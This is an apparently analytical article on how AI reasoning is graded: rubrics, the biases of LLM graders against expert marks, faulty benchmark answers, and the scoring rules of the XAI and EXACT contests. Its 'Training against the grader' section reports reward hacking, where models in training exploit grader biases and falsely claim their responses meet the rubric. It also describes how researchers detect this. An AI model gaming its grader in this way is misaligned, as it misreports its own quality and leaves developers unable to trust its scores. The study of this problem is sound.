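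The new scores differ a lot from answer accuracy. Of nine small open models, Qwen2.5-7B had the highest accuracy across six benchmarks but came seventh on the new score. Two other models answered 63.6% of one set of mathematics problems correctly, yet their scores differed by 16.5 points out of 100. Such gaps reflect both reasoning quality and the filter, which penalises a model whose best reasoning is not its most confident. For example, Phi-4-Reasoning averaged 81.5 on the most confident half of its responses but 69.7 on the most confident tenth.

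The four criteria also overlap. Across models and benchmarks, the correlations between faithfulness, utility and coherence ranged from 0.90 to 0.98, and ranking the models by faithfulness alone gave almost the same order as using all four. The rubric therefore measures something closer to two qualities than four, and one flaw can lower three marks. In one of Pathak and colleagues' examples, Phi-4-Reasoning solved a simple word problem and then kept repeating itself. It got 5 for factuality but 2 for each of the others, giving a reasoning score of 0.44. If the repetition had lowered only the coherence mark, the score would have been 0.81.

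Another model was asked to find the greatest common factor of 6432 and 132 and add 11. It first gave the factor as 4, then found 12 by factorising both numbers, wrote that it was confused, checked again, and correctly answered 23. The grader gave it 2 on every criterion, for a score of 0.25. Under IMO-ProofBench's instructions, abandoned attempts don't count against a solution that ends up complete and correct, so the same text could have earned full marks. Both rules are defensible, but the grader's rule measures how pleasant the response is to read, while IMO-ProofBench's measures whether it establishes the answer.

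### Good form, bad reasoning

An experiment with economics questions shows what happens if a rubric mixes form with soundness. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 language models 60 graduate microeconomics problems, with and without a red herring. This was a passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but did not change the answer or the way to reach it. A model grader with a worked solution gave each response four yes-or-no marks. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the shares of "yes" were:

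| Mark | Without red herring | With red herring |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer is correct | 0.622 | 0.491 |
| Reasoning matches the worked solution | 0.579 | 0.459 |
| Answer follows from the reasoning shown | 0.859 | 0.846 |
| Response contains an explanation | 0.932 | 0.924 |

The red herring made the answers and the reasoning much worse, but the responses still looked like proper solutions. Scores on a rubric using only the last two marks would have fallen by about 1 percentage point. The average of all four marks would have fallen by about 7 points, roughly half the real loss in accuracy.

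On the third mark, which Akimitsu calls coherence, Answer A to the collision question would even score higher than Answer B, although B is the better answer. This is because A's 5 m/s follows from its false premises, while B's 4 m/s does not follow from its correct equation. Coherence is still worth recording because it helps locate errors. The error is probably near the end of a response with sound reasoning and low coherence, and earlier in one with high coherence and a wrong answer.

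The reasoning mark also has weaknesses. The grader could see the correct answer, so it may have given reasoning a lower mark when the answer was wrong, and it may have failed valid arguments that differed from the worked solution. Neither problem affects the finding that form barely changed while accuracy fell. Akimitsu didn't grade clarity of style, but the same argument applies to it. A fluent writer can describe the wrong economic model as clearly as the right one, so points for clarity should not offset points lost on soundness. Olympiad graders take no points off for style as long as they can follow the proof.

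### When the reference is wrong

Every rubric relies on its author having solved the problem correctly. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-examine six benchmarks that mark only final answers. They sorted 308 apparent model errors by cause. The question or reference answer was at fault in 194 cases, the grader in 95, and the model in 19.

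Those proportions don't apply to the benchmarks as a whole. On four of them, the physicists checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, and such questions are more likely to be faulty. The results for the other two are more representative, because the physicists checked questions regardless of how the model had done. They found faults in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and liquids, and in 21 of the 56 they checked in CritPt, a set of research-level problems.

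One CritPt question asked for the lowest energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two standard conventions to use. The conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four, so a physicist could derive the answer correctly and still be marked wrong. The repaired question specifies the convention. On PHYBench, the main problem was the grader, which gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the reference answer was written in the equivalent form √6*P*/18.

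Ansari and colleagues then corrected the marking and repaired or removed the faulty questions:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol, before and after (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | 47.3 → 78.7 | 41.0 → 64.9 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0 → 87.2 | 50.5 → 78.1 |
| CritPt | 32.3 → 87.5 | 17.7 → 54.6 |
| PHYBench | 26.5 → 90.2 | 46.5 → 89.9 |

The faults affected some models more than others. Gemini's 20-point lead on PHYBench disappeared, while GPT-5.6 Sol's lead on CritPt more than doubled. The "after" scores come from fewer questions, and for CritPt also from a different evaluation procedure, so the increases are not due only to better references.

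The more items a rubric has, the more likely it is to contain a mistake. If each of ten items independently had a 5% chance of being faulty, about 40% of rubrics would contain at least one fault. A single faulty one-point item does limited damage, since a correct solution would still get 9 out of 10. An early mistake does more damage if the rubric's author carries it through the later items. If four points depend on it, a correct solution can get at most 6, while one that repeats the mistake can get full marks.

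FrontierScience has at least two experts review each research question, but its model grader must treat the rubric as correct even if it would otherwise judge it wrong. This keeps the marking consistent but hides any faults in the rubric. The grader could follow the rubric and separately flag items that seem wrong, so that an expert could check those without re-marking everything.

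## How well can a language model grade reasoning?

Many benchmarks use a language model to apply the rubric because experts are slow and expensive. The grader is usually a general-purpose model given a long prompt with the question, the response and often a reference solution and a rubric. Ospanov and colleagues reproduce three such prompts for olympiad proofs. Under the first, the grader must give points and a reason for each rubric item. Under the second, it must give a single total, and the prompt includes a warning about solutions that "pretend" to be correct. Under the third, it must give a total, an assessment and a list of errors. A program then extracts the score from the grader's reply.

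To check a model's grades, researchers have people mark the same responses. Suppose an expert gives four proofs 0, 0, 1 and 7 points, and a model gives them 3, 3, 4 and 7. Both rank the proofs the same way, and the Pearson correlation between their marks is 0.99. But the model's marks are 2.25 points too high on average, and it gave almost half marks to two proofs that the expert marked 0.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) catches this. It is a version of Cohen's kappa for marks on a scale, and it counts a three-point disagreement nine times as heavily as a one-point disagreement:

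- QWK = 1 − (average squared difference between the two graders' marks) / (average squared difference after pairing their marks at random)

In the example, QWK is 1 − 6.75/16.25, or 0.58. If nearly every response gets the same mark, random pairing also produces small differences, so QWK can be low even though the graders rarely disagree. Studies therefore often also report the average error in points and the bias, which is the model's average mark minus the human average.

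### Two results that seem to conflict

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) argues that a cheap model grades as well as an expensive one if it has a good rubric. Lin had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Lin added a sheet of official answers and an empty sheet to the six answer sheets, then had the same six model configurations each grade all eight sheets three times, for a total of 3,456 grades.

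Differences between the models' answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and the choice of grader explained 0.2%. Six more expensive configurations gave nearly the same marks. Lin then removed parts of the rubric for twelve of the questions. Removing the criteria and point levels but keeping the official answer left the intraclass correlation between graders almost unchanged (0.880 to 0.888). When Lin removed the official answer too, the correlation fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks.

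Ospanov and colleagues found that a rubric can make grading worse. They planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO, which produced 48 proofs that look much like good ones. Two experts agreed on the marks with a QWK of 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and three models did worse with that material than without it:

| Grader | QWK without | QWK with | Average error without (points) | Average error with (points) |
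|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.08 | 2.44 | 3.07 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.46 | 0.42 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 1.88 | 2.23 |

One of the proofs, which experts scored 0, defines a graph incorrectly and then applies the right theorem to it. Without the marking scheme, Kimi-K2.5 found six major problems and gave the proof an average of 0.7 points over 16 attempts. With the scheme, it gave full marks all 16 times. The scheme allotted points for defining a graph, using the theorem and reducing the problem, and the proof contained something resembling each of these steps.

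The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Lin | Ospanov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Exam questions, typically answered in a few hundred characters | Long proofs with planted errors |
| Graders | GPT-5.6 and Claude models from 2026 | A wider range, from Qwen3-8B to Gemini 3 Pro |
| Reference material | Official answers for 16 of the 24 questions, criteria for 18 | A full solution and a marking scheme for every problem |
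| Compared with | Other model graders | Human experts |

The last row matters most. Lin's 0.2% measures how much the six graders differ from each other, so it would not rise if all six gave full marks to the same bad proof. Lin had no human marks and checked accuracy only on the empty sheet, which always got 0, and on the official answers, which averaged 99% of full marks. Neither sheet contains wrong answers that resemble right ones, the kind that misled the graders of the olympiad proofs.

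An official answer also helps less in grading a proof. Many exam answers are right if they match the key. Without the key, Lin's graders could still tell good answers from bad on questions they could solve themselves. On questions they could only check against the key, the difference they found between good and bad answers shrank by about two-thirds. An olympiad problem usually states what to prove, so the reference solution only shows one valid proof, and the grader still has to find any flaws in a different one.

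The measurements don't contradict each other, but Lin's title is too strong. On the olympiad proofs, the results depended heavily on which model did the grading. With the same prompt and marking scheme, QWK was 0.20 for Kimi-K2.5, 0.45 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.59 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Switching between the three prompts changed any one model's QWK by at most 0.12. The evidence that the official answer accounts for nearly all of the rubric's effect is also thin. Three of the twelve questions had no official answer to remove, and only five separated the answers well enough for Lin to measure how removing the official answer changed that separation.

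One case reported by Ospanov and colleagues is evidence against their suggestion that larger models avoid the trap. Gemini 3 Pro took off points for the faulty definition in a graph proof like the one above, then gave full credit for the steps that depended on it. Its most common grade for that proof was 6, and the experts' was 0. Across the 48 proofs, its grades were 1.4 points too high on average. Taking the most common of 16 grades did not help, because the grades were usually the same.

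Grading did improve when the model wrote the best defence of each possible grade from 0 to 7, then rated those defences. QWK rose from 0.45 to 0.63 and the bias fell to 0.3 points. Ties went to the lower grade, which probably accounts for some of the fall in bias.

### Model grades against expert grades

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compares model and human grades on a much larger scale. Five models wrote proofs for 272 university-level problems. Seven models and 48 human evaluators with doctoral-level training then graded the proofs from 0 to 1, with 0.9 or higher counting as a pass.

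The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, including three-quarters of those the experts failed. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' pass rate, at 72.2%, but only because its mistakes partly cancelled out. It passed 39.6% of the proofs the experts failed and failed 12.3% of those they passed.

GPT-5.2 Pro, which Gonzalez and colleagues consider the best grader overall, passed 38.0% of the bad proofs. It passed 74.1% of all proofs, which implies that it failed about 9% of the good ones. If these error rates are the same for every system, a 10-point difference between two systems' true pass rates shrinks to about 5 points in the grader's results.

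The bias also depends on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's average score was 0.36 too high and Qwen 2.5 Max's was 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, the average scores from DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 were about 0.15 too low, perhaps because these models deduct marks for leaving out standard steps that experts accept without seeing them written out. A benchmark's scores could therefore be accurate on average and still misrepresent which subjects a system is good at.

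QEDBench has two rubrics for each problem. The expert rubric lets a proof skip steps a specialist would find obvious, while the course rubric judges it by what students have been taught and penalises advanced theorems used without derivation. The human graders used only the expert rubric, while the models used both. GPT-5.2 Pro's grades had a correlation with the human grades of 0.69 under the expert rubric and 0.67 under the course rubric, and Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the model largely applies its own standard of correctness whichever rubric it is given.

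The correlations are weak evidence for that, because no human grades exist for the course rubric. If the model had applied that rubric perfectly, it should have agreed less with the experts, who used the other one. The scores are stronger evidence, since switching to the course rubric lowered the average for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs only from 0.957 to 0.926. But even a drop that small would be reasonable if few of the proofs relied on advanced theorems, so the test needs human grades under both rubrics.

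### Partial credit

Language models are better at recognising a complete proof than at deciding how many points an incomplete one deserves. *REFGRADER* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia et al., 2025), a study by much of the team behind *Brains vs. Bytes*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade proofs from MathArena without any reference material. The model's marks were within one point of the human marks for 32% of the proofs, whereas giving every proof the most common human mark would have been that close for 56%. The model almost never gave less than 3 points. Its marks still had a correlation of 0.66 with the human marks, mostly because it could tell complete proofs from incomplete ones.

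Mahdavi and colleagues then had the model derive a rubric. The model groups human solutions to a problem by approach and finds the group closest to the proof being graded. It breaks a solution from that group into its main steps, divides seven points among them, and grades the proof against this rubric.

| Grader's material | QWK, MathArena proofs | QWK, olympiad shortlist proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 0.36 | 0.43 |
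| Plus the closest reference solutions | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Plus a derived rubric (basic version) | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Plus a derived rubric (best version) | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Here the rubric helps more than the reference solution does, the opposite of Lin's result. This is probably because most of Lin's answers were nearly right, so graders had little partial credit to assign. Averaging repeated grades from the simpler methods did not produce the same gain, so the gain doesn't come just from using more computing power.

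Model graders are not always too lenient. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared teaching assistants with o3-mini, an early-2025 model, on 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question. Graduate and undergraduate assistants chose the same rubric item for solution quality 86.7% of the time. The model's choice matched the graduates' 67.3% of the time and the undergraduates' 62.7% of the time. On the last part, the graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on 93.3% of the answers, but the model matched either of them on only a third.

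The model usually found real mistakes but deducted more marks for them. It also marked students down for skipping steps the course allowed them to omit, and sometimes for taking a different route from the instructor's solution. A reference solution can make a grader too strict as well as too generous. The study covers one question in one course, but its finding about skipped steps is consistent with the low marks in complex analysis at QEDBench.

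Some criteria are much harder for models than others. In Tithi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The Promise and Limits of LLMs in Constructing Proofs and Hints*, two experts and a model grader rated explanations of hints for logic students from 1 to 4:

| Criterion | Experts' average | Model's average | QWK between experts | QWK between experts and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rules and fits the student's work | 3.90 | 3.81 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
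| Is clear | 3.09 | 2.92 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Justifies the suggested step | 2.24 | 2.39 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Explains how the step serves a larger subgoal | 1.66 | 2.47 | 0.79 | 0.16 |

The model rated justification slightly higher than the experts did, and subgoals much higher. Its subgoal ratings barely correlated with theirs (0.08), so subtracting a constant would not correct the ratings. The 0.30 in the first row is less worrying, because both averages are close to the maximum and QWK is unreliable when marks vary so little.

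### How a right answer misleads the grader

Sun and colleagues also investigated why the models in the first section missed flawed reasoning when the final answer was right. All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, so they could do the mathematics needed to check the solutions. But they often solved the problem themselves, found that their answer matched the one given, and then overlooked or excused the flaws.

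In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the task is to find the number of trucks. The flawed solution never sets up an equation and instead attributes its answer of 20 to a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with reasoning about the total that the student had not written.

Sun and colleagues tested how the final answer affects grading in four open models. They took flawed solutions with correct answers that a model had accepted, and raised the final number by one. The model then rejected between 51% and 87% of them. Leaving the text unchanged and replacing only the model's internal activity at the answer with the activity from the wrong-answer version had a similar effect. The rejections are correct, since a wrong answer deserves a lower grade. But the reasoning was equally bad in both versions,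 which means the model had accepted it the first time because the answer was right.

Models caught most circular arguments, but every model did badly when an essential step was missing. People also did badly in those cases, scoring close to chance. Some of these low scores surely come from disagreement about how much a solution may leave out, rather than failure to notice the gap.

Hiding the final answer until the grader has judged the reasoning can reduce the answer's influence, though a capable model can often work the answer out.

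### Length, formatting and family

Lin found no preference among model graders for long answers or for answers from related models, though critics often say they have both. Within a question, longer answers got higher marks, but Claude Sonnet 5's answers were more than twice as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's and earned about the same overall. Lin concludes that graders reward completeness, and that complete answers tend to be longer. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because a bonus for length could have offset slightly worse answers from Sonnet.

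The evidence on whether graders favor models from their own family is stronger. After controlling for the human grades and each grader's general strictness, Gonzalez and colleagues found that sharing a family had an effect of between −0.014 and +0.033 on their scale from 0 to 1. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick did give somewhat higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, but the correlations were only about 0.16, and GPT-5.2 Pro did not show the effect.

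### Training against the grader

Small biases matter much more when developers use the grader for training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a prompt, the grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the score as the sum of true quality, the grader's biases, and noise. Training can raise the score by improving true quality or by exploiting the biases, and exploiting a bias is often easier than reasoning better.

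*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that during training against a rubric grader, some responses claimed to be correct or to meet the rubric. A keyword search flagged these responses, which had an average score of 0.83. The average fell to 0.42 when a model regraded them and had to quote supporting text for each criterion. Stricter instructions would probably lower the scores of honest responses too, so not all of the drop is due to the false claims. At one point in training, all eight responses got full rubric credit on 41.2% of prompts, so the rubric score no longer separated better responses from worse ones on those prompts.

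Researchers can detect when a model is learning to exploit its grader by using a second grader that plays no part in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger model from another family to regrade responses every 20 training steps. If the second grader is only stricter, the gap between the two sets of scores stays constant. If the training grader's scores rise while the second grader's fall, the model is learning to exploit the training grader. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three models as the second grader and counts a criterion as met only if all three models mark it as met. That rule makes the panel strict from the start, so a gap that grows during training is better evidence of exploitation than a gap that is merely large.

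Another approach is to reward an explanation only if it is useful. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, trained one model to write reasoning for a second, fixed model, which then produced the answer. Half of the reward was for the final result. The other half was:

- Rubric score × (success rate with the reasoning − success rate without it)

Reasoning with a rubric score of 0.9 that raises the success rate from 40% to 70% gets 0.27 (0.9 × 0.3) for this part, while reasoning with the same rubric score that doesn't help gets 0. If reasoning lowers the success rate, a higher rubric score increases the penalty, which is a little odd. Compared with training on results alone, this method improved average accuracy for all three model families, by 2.0 to 2.6 points on code and 0.8 to 4.5 points on mathematics. The comparison does not separate the benefit of using a rubric score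 from the benefit of multiplying it by the change in success rate.

### What to publish about a grader

A benchmark's makers should publish enough for readers to estimate how much of a score comes from the grader:

- The exact model and settings, the full prompt, and the reference material. Adding a marking scheme moved one proof from 0.7 points to 7.
- Agreement with experts on the benchmark's own responses, next to the agreement between experts. The shares of good responses failed and bad responses passed should be separate, and broken down by subject. If the grader passes about 10% of bad responses, measuring that rate to within 5 points takes roughly 140 responses that experts have failed.
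- Results on responses designed to fool it, such as wrong proofs that follow the rubric's outline and right answers with a step removed. Empty sheets and official answers are too easy.
- Scores from a second grader of a different family, repeated as new systems enter. If the two graders' scores begin to diverge, developers may be training against the first.
- The responses and grades themselves, so that others can mark them again.

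## What happened when one competition scored answers, premises, reasoning and a live defence?

Most of the benchmarks described so far grade one or two parts of a system's work. One contest graded four things: the answer, the premises cited for it, the written reasoning, and the team's defence of its design before a panel of professors. The URA Research Group at Ho Chi Minh City University of Technology has held the contest twice with partners abroad, as the XAI (explainable AI) Challenge in 2025 and as EXACT in 2026. Both editions were part of the programme of the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks. The scoring rules changed a lot between them, and the published results are detailed enough to work out how some of the rules affected the rankings.

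### Questions about university rules

Nguyen, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning in Educational QA Systems*, describe the first edition, which attracted 107 people in 28 teams. Each system received a question and a list of premises in English. It had to return an answer, the numbers of the premises that support it, and a short explanation, without looking anything up elsewhere. One sample record has these premises, slightly reworded:

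1. Every enrolled student who completes at least 80% of the assignments passes the course.
2. A student who attends all lectures has a better chance in the final exam.
3. A student who gets tutoring or does extra practice is more likely to improve their grades.
4. No student who fails to hand in the research paper passes the course.
5. At least one student on academic probation later graduates with honours.

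One question is whether a student who attends every lecture but hands in no paper still fails the course, despite the better chance in the exam. The answer is yes, and the gold set is {2, 4}.

A program built on the logic solver Z3 wrote the premises as logical formulas. It generated original premises from standard rules of inference, combined pairs of them into derived ones, and added unrelated premises. Z3 checked each formula, and the program dropped duplicates. ChatGPT then turned the formulas into English, and trained students corrected the result.

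This produced 481 records for training and 50 for testing, and the two sets differed considerably. Only 16 of the training records required a numerical answer, compared with 16 of the 50 test records. The test records were also shorter, with about six premises each instead of ten.

Nguyen and colleagues defend exact match for premises on the grounds that each question has only one minimal supporting set, but their published procedure doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the program starts with "a student who fails twice repeats the year" and "a student who repeats the year loses the scholarship", and derives "a student who fails twice loses the scholarship". If all three end up in the same record, a question about whether a student who fails twice loses the scholarship has two minimal sets, the derived premise alone and the two original premises together. Z3 could find both, but the published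 procedure uses it only to check premises as the program creates them. It is also hard to say what a minimal supporting set would be for a question whose right answer is "Uncertain", because no subset of the premises settles it.

Teams could use open models with fewer than 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) without penalty, while entries that relied entirely on proprietary models ranked lower. Each system had 60 seconds per question. The winning team passed each question through several small models, one of which translated the premises for Z3. Another finalist trained separate models to give the answer, choose the premises and write the explanation.

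### A gate that cancelled the weights

The selection round had two phases, both on the same 50 private test cases, with two days in between for teams to improve their systems. Write P1 for the answer score and P2 for the premise score, each 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The score for one item was:

- Item score = 0.5 × P1 + 0.5 × P2
- But if P1 × P2 = 0, the item score is 0

Because of the gate, an item scores 1 if the answer and the premises are both exactly right, and 0 otherwise. The weights therefore have no effect, and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would have produced the same scores.

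A gate like this can easily reverse a ranking. Suppose one team answers 35 of 50 questions correctly and cites exactly the right premises for 20 of those. Another team answers only 25 correctly but cites the right premises for 23. If neither gets the premises right on any other question, the scores are:

| | 35 right answers, 20 with exact premises | 25 right answers, 23 with exact premises |
|---|---|---|
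| Without the gate | 27.5 | 24 |
| With the gate | 20 | 23 |

There is good reason for the gate, because a student who wants to contest a decision needs the right rule as well as the right answer, and a system that cites the wrong rule may have guessed. But combined with exact match, the gate penalises one harmless extra premise as severely as a wrong answer. It also means that a correct system loses all credit for an item if the gold set is faulty.

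The organisers expected some faults, because they paid teams a bonus for reporting them. Teams earned it for valid reports of wrong annotations, ambiguous premises and the like. The formula for the selection score was:

- Selection score = 0.6 × (0.7 × Phase 1 items + 0.3 × Phase 1 bonus) + 0.4 × (0.9 × Phase 2 items + 0.1 × Phase 2 bonus)

"Items" here is the sum of the 50 item scores. Nguyen and colleagues list these results for the five finalists:

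| Team | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Selection score | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19.90 | 21.00 | 20.34 | 2 |
| B | 19.10 | 22.05 | 20.28 | 1 |
| C | 13.85 | 25.80 | 18.63 | 4 |
| D | 17.60 | 18.45 | 17.94 | 5 |
| E | 18.45 | 16.65 | 17.73 | 3 |

The published phase scores must be the parts in brackets, which already include the bonus for reporting errors. They can't be plain counts of correct items, because each item is worth 0 or 1 and some of the scores aren't whole numbers. They also give the selection score with no further bonus. For Team A, 0.6 × 19.90 + 0.4 × 21.00 = 20.34, and the same calculation matches the selection score to two decimal places for all five teams.

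We therefore can't tell how accurate the systems were. Team A's 19.90 in Phase 1 could come from 28 correct items and a bonus of 1, or from 22 correct items and a bonus of 15. A team that got every item right in both phases and reported no errors would have scored only 39. Nguyen and colleagues take the modest scores as a sign of how hard the task was because the best selection score was less than half of a possible 50, but that comparison is right only if the bonus could also reach 50.

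The changes between phases are just as hard to interpret. Team C's score rose by 86%, which the organisers call a substantial improvement. But the weight on items also rose from 0.7 to 0.9, so a team with no bonus would have gained 29% without improving. Team C surely improved, because its Phase 1 score of 13.85 allows at most 19 correct items, but the size of the gain is unknown. Team E's decline may partly reflect a smaller weight on its error reports. None of these scores includes a grade for the written explanations, which nobody graded until the final.

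### Half the marks, or a sixth?

The five finalists ran their systems on five new questions before the panel. URA Research Group's *Recap of the XAI Challenge at IJCNN 2025* (2025) names three professors as judges and Stubborn_Strrawberries as the winning team. The professors gave each explanation a score P3 between 0 and 1 for clarity, coherence and fidelity to the cited premises. Each team also gave a seven-minute presentation and answered questions, and the judges rated both parts from 1 to 5. The published formulas are:

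- Item score = 0.5 × P1 + 0.3 × P2 + 0.2 × P3
- System score = the sum of the five item scores
- Presentation score = (rating for the talk + rating for the answers) / 10
- Final score = 0.5 × system score + 0.5 × presentation score

The gate still applied, so an item earned nothing unless its answer and premises were both exactly right. If they were, it earned 0.8, plus up to 0.2 for the explanation. Even a clear explanation earned nothing if the answer was wrong or the item included one premise too many.

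The presentation accounts for a sixth of the 3.0 points available, even though the last formula gives it the same weight as the system score. The system score is a sum that can reach 5, while the presentation score can't exceed 1, so they contribute at most 2.5 and 0.5 points to the final score. The worst possible presentation still earns 0.1 points because the lowest rating is 1, not 0. The best presentation therefore earns 0.4 points more than the worst, which is what a team gains from one more item with the right answer, the right premises and a worthless explanation.

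The organisers may have meant the two halves to count equally and divided the system score by five, which would have made a big difference. Suppose one team gets full marks on four items and nothing on the fifth, and the judges rate both parts of its presentation 2. A second team gets full marks on three items and 5 for both parts of its presentation.

| | Four items, ratings of 2 | Three items, ratings of 5 |
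|---|---|---|
| System score added up, as printed | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| System score averaged over the five items | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The better system wins under the printed formula but loses to the one with the better presentation under the other version. Nguyen and colleagues give the final ranks but not the scores, so we can't tell from the results which version the judges used.

The final changed the order of the finalists. Team B overtook Team A, which had led by only 0.06 points. Team E rose from fifth to third according to the organisers' table, although they write in their commentary that it kept its selection rank. Team C, which had by far the best Phase 2 score, finished fourth. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such shifts to the range of things the final tested, including how well teams could explain their design.

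Chance could explain much of the reordering. Over five items, a system that gets 40% of items fully right would beat one that gets 60% about 17% of the time, and tie with it another 20% of the time. Five teams form ten pairs in which something similar could happen, and only three pairs changed places.

### Physics, partial credit and speed

The 2026 edition was larger, with 50 teams in the first selection round and 35 in the second. Its organisers also tightened the limit on models. According to URA Research Group's *EXACT 2026*, the official contest page, every language model in a system had to be open and have at most 8 billion parameters. Teams that used a closed model would be disqualified. Teams were welcome to use logic solvers but did not have to.

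Besides answering questions on university rules (Task 1), systems now had to solve physics problems (Task 2), mostly on circuits and electrostatics. The physics problems came without premises, so systems had to supply the relevant laws themselves. The page's sample problem is to find the energy stored in a 100-microfarad capacitor at 30 volts. Its worked steps are correct and give 0.045 joules, but the reference answer is 45 joules, a thousand times too large.

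Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain the scoring in *CoTu at EXACT 2026*, which describes the system their team, CoTu, entered. For items on university rules, P1 was again 1 or 0, but P2 was now the F1 score of the cited premises. Physics items had no premise score, and an answer counted as right if the number was close enough and the unit matched.

- Task 1 item = 0.5 × P1 + 0.5 × P2 + time bonus
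- Task 2 item = P1 + time bonus
- Time bonus = 0.1 × (1 − seconds taken / 60), for right answers only

The change from exact match to F1, and the removal of the gate, made the scoring of Task 1 far more lenient. For the question about the student who hands in no paper, with gold set {2, 4}, the two editions would give these scores before any bonus:

| What the system returns | 2025 selection round | 2026 |
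|---|---|---|
| Right answer, cites 2 and 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Right answer, cites 1, 2 and 4 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Right answer, cites only 4 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Right answer, cites nothing | 0 | 0.50 |
| Wrong answer, cites 2 and 4 | 0 | 0.50 |

The last two rows get the same score, although a student would probably prefer a right answer without sources to a wrong answer with good ones. But a student who reads Premises 2 and 4 could notice that the answer is wrong.

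The time bonus gave an instant right answer 0.1 more than one that took the full minute, as much as a system loses when its premise F1 drops from 1 to 0.80. An instant right answer that cited one superfluous premise alongside two correct ones would therefore tie with a flawless answer that took the full minute. The bonus also depended on hardware, which teams supplied themselves. CoTu ran its model on a B200, a powerful Nvidia data-centre chip, and a team running the same software on an older machine would have earned a smaller bonus. The organisers dropped the bonus for the final.

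### How CoTu's system worked

CoTu used a model with 4 billion parameters, half the permitted size. The model did not answer questions directly. For physics problems, it wrote a short Python program that calculated the result. For questions about university rules, it translated the premises and the proposed conclusion into formulas, and Z3 then ran two tests:

1. Add the negation of the conclusion to the premises. If that produces a contradiction, the conclusion follows, and the answer is yes.
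2. Otherwise, add the conclusion itself. If that produces a contradiction, the conclusion is false, and the answer is no.

If neither test produced a contradiction, the answer was "Uncertain". When a program failed to run, the model was given the error and could retry up to twice. If the main system hadn't finished within 54 seconds, a faster version of the same model made three attempts, and the majority answer was used. Ties went to the attempt that cited the fewest premises.

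Tran and colleagues describe the deductions as free of hallucination, provided that the translation is faithful. That condition matters because the first test succeeds for any conclusion when the premises contradict each other. Suppose the sample record also included a student, Mai, who completed 90% of the assignments but handed in no paper. Premise 1 would imply that she passes, and Premise 4 would imply that she doesn't. The system would then answer yes both when asked whether Mai passes and when asked whether she fails. A small translation mistake could create the same kind of conflict between rules that are compatible in English.

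The data may also have contained faulty questions. Before training, CoTu ran the official questions on university rules through an automatic check for undefined symbols and unresolved references, which rejected 86 of 808. Nobody reports checking the rejections by hand, so some of those questions may have been fine. For the questions that passed, a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote reasoning and programs, and CoTu trained its small model to imitate them. The rules allowed this if teams disclosed it, because the size limit applied only to models that ran during the contest.

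The newly trained model replaced the original one after the first selection round. Accuracy improved, and the average time on questions about university rules fell from 32.5 to 12.1 seconds. The questions and other parts of the system changed too, so training may not explain all of the improvement.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 answers (of 25) | 21.00 | 22.00 |
| Task 1 premises (of 25) | 21.48 | 24.20 |
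| Task 1 score (average of the two rows above) | 21.24 | 23.10 |
| Task 2 score (of 25) | 25.00 | 25.00 |
| Time bonus (of 5) | 2.78 | 4.10 |
| Total | 49.02 | 52.20 |
| Rank | 4th of 50 | 6th of 35 |

Speed accounted for over 40% of the improvement in the total, but CoTu still slipped from fourth to sixth. With Task 2 already at its maximum score, strong systems differed only in their premises, a few difficult answers and speed.

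In Round 2, CoTu earned 24.20 points for its premises but answered only 22 questions correctly. A premise score can't exceed 1 per question, so at least 2.20 of those points came from the three questions it got wrong, an average F1 of at least 0.73. If premises had earned credit only when the answer was correct, CoTu's Task 1 score would have been 22.0 or slightly less, instead of 23.10.

One would expect this design to produce high premise scores on wrong answers, because the system can pick out the relevant rules and then mistranslate one of them, and Z3 will draw valid inferences from the mistranslation. Schuff and colleagues would presumably approve of the partial credit, since they objected that HotpotQA's joint score gives nothing for useful evidence when the answer is wrong. But partial credit also meant that the system could score 23.10 out of 25 on Task 1 with only 20 questions that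 had both a good answer and a good citation.

### Where the points went

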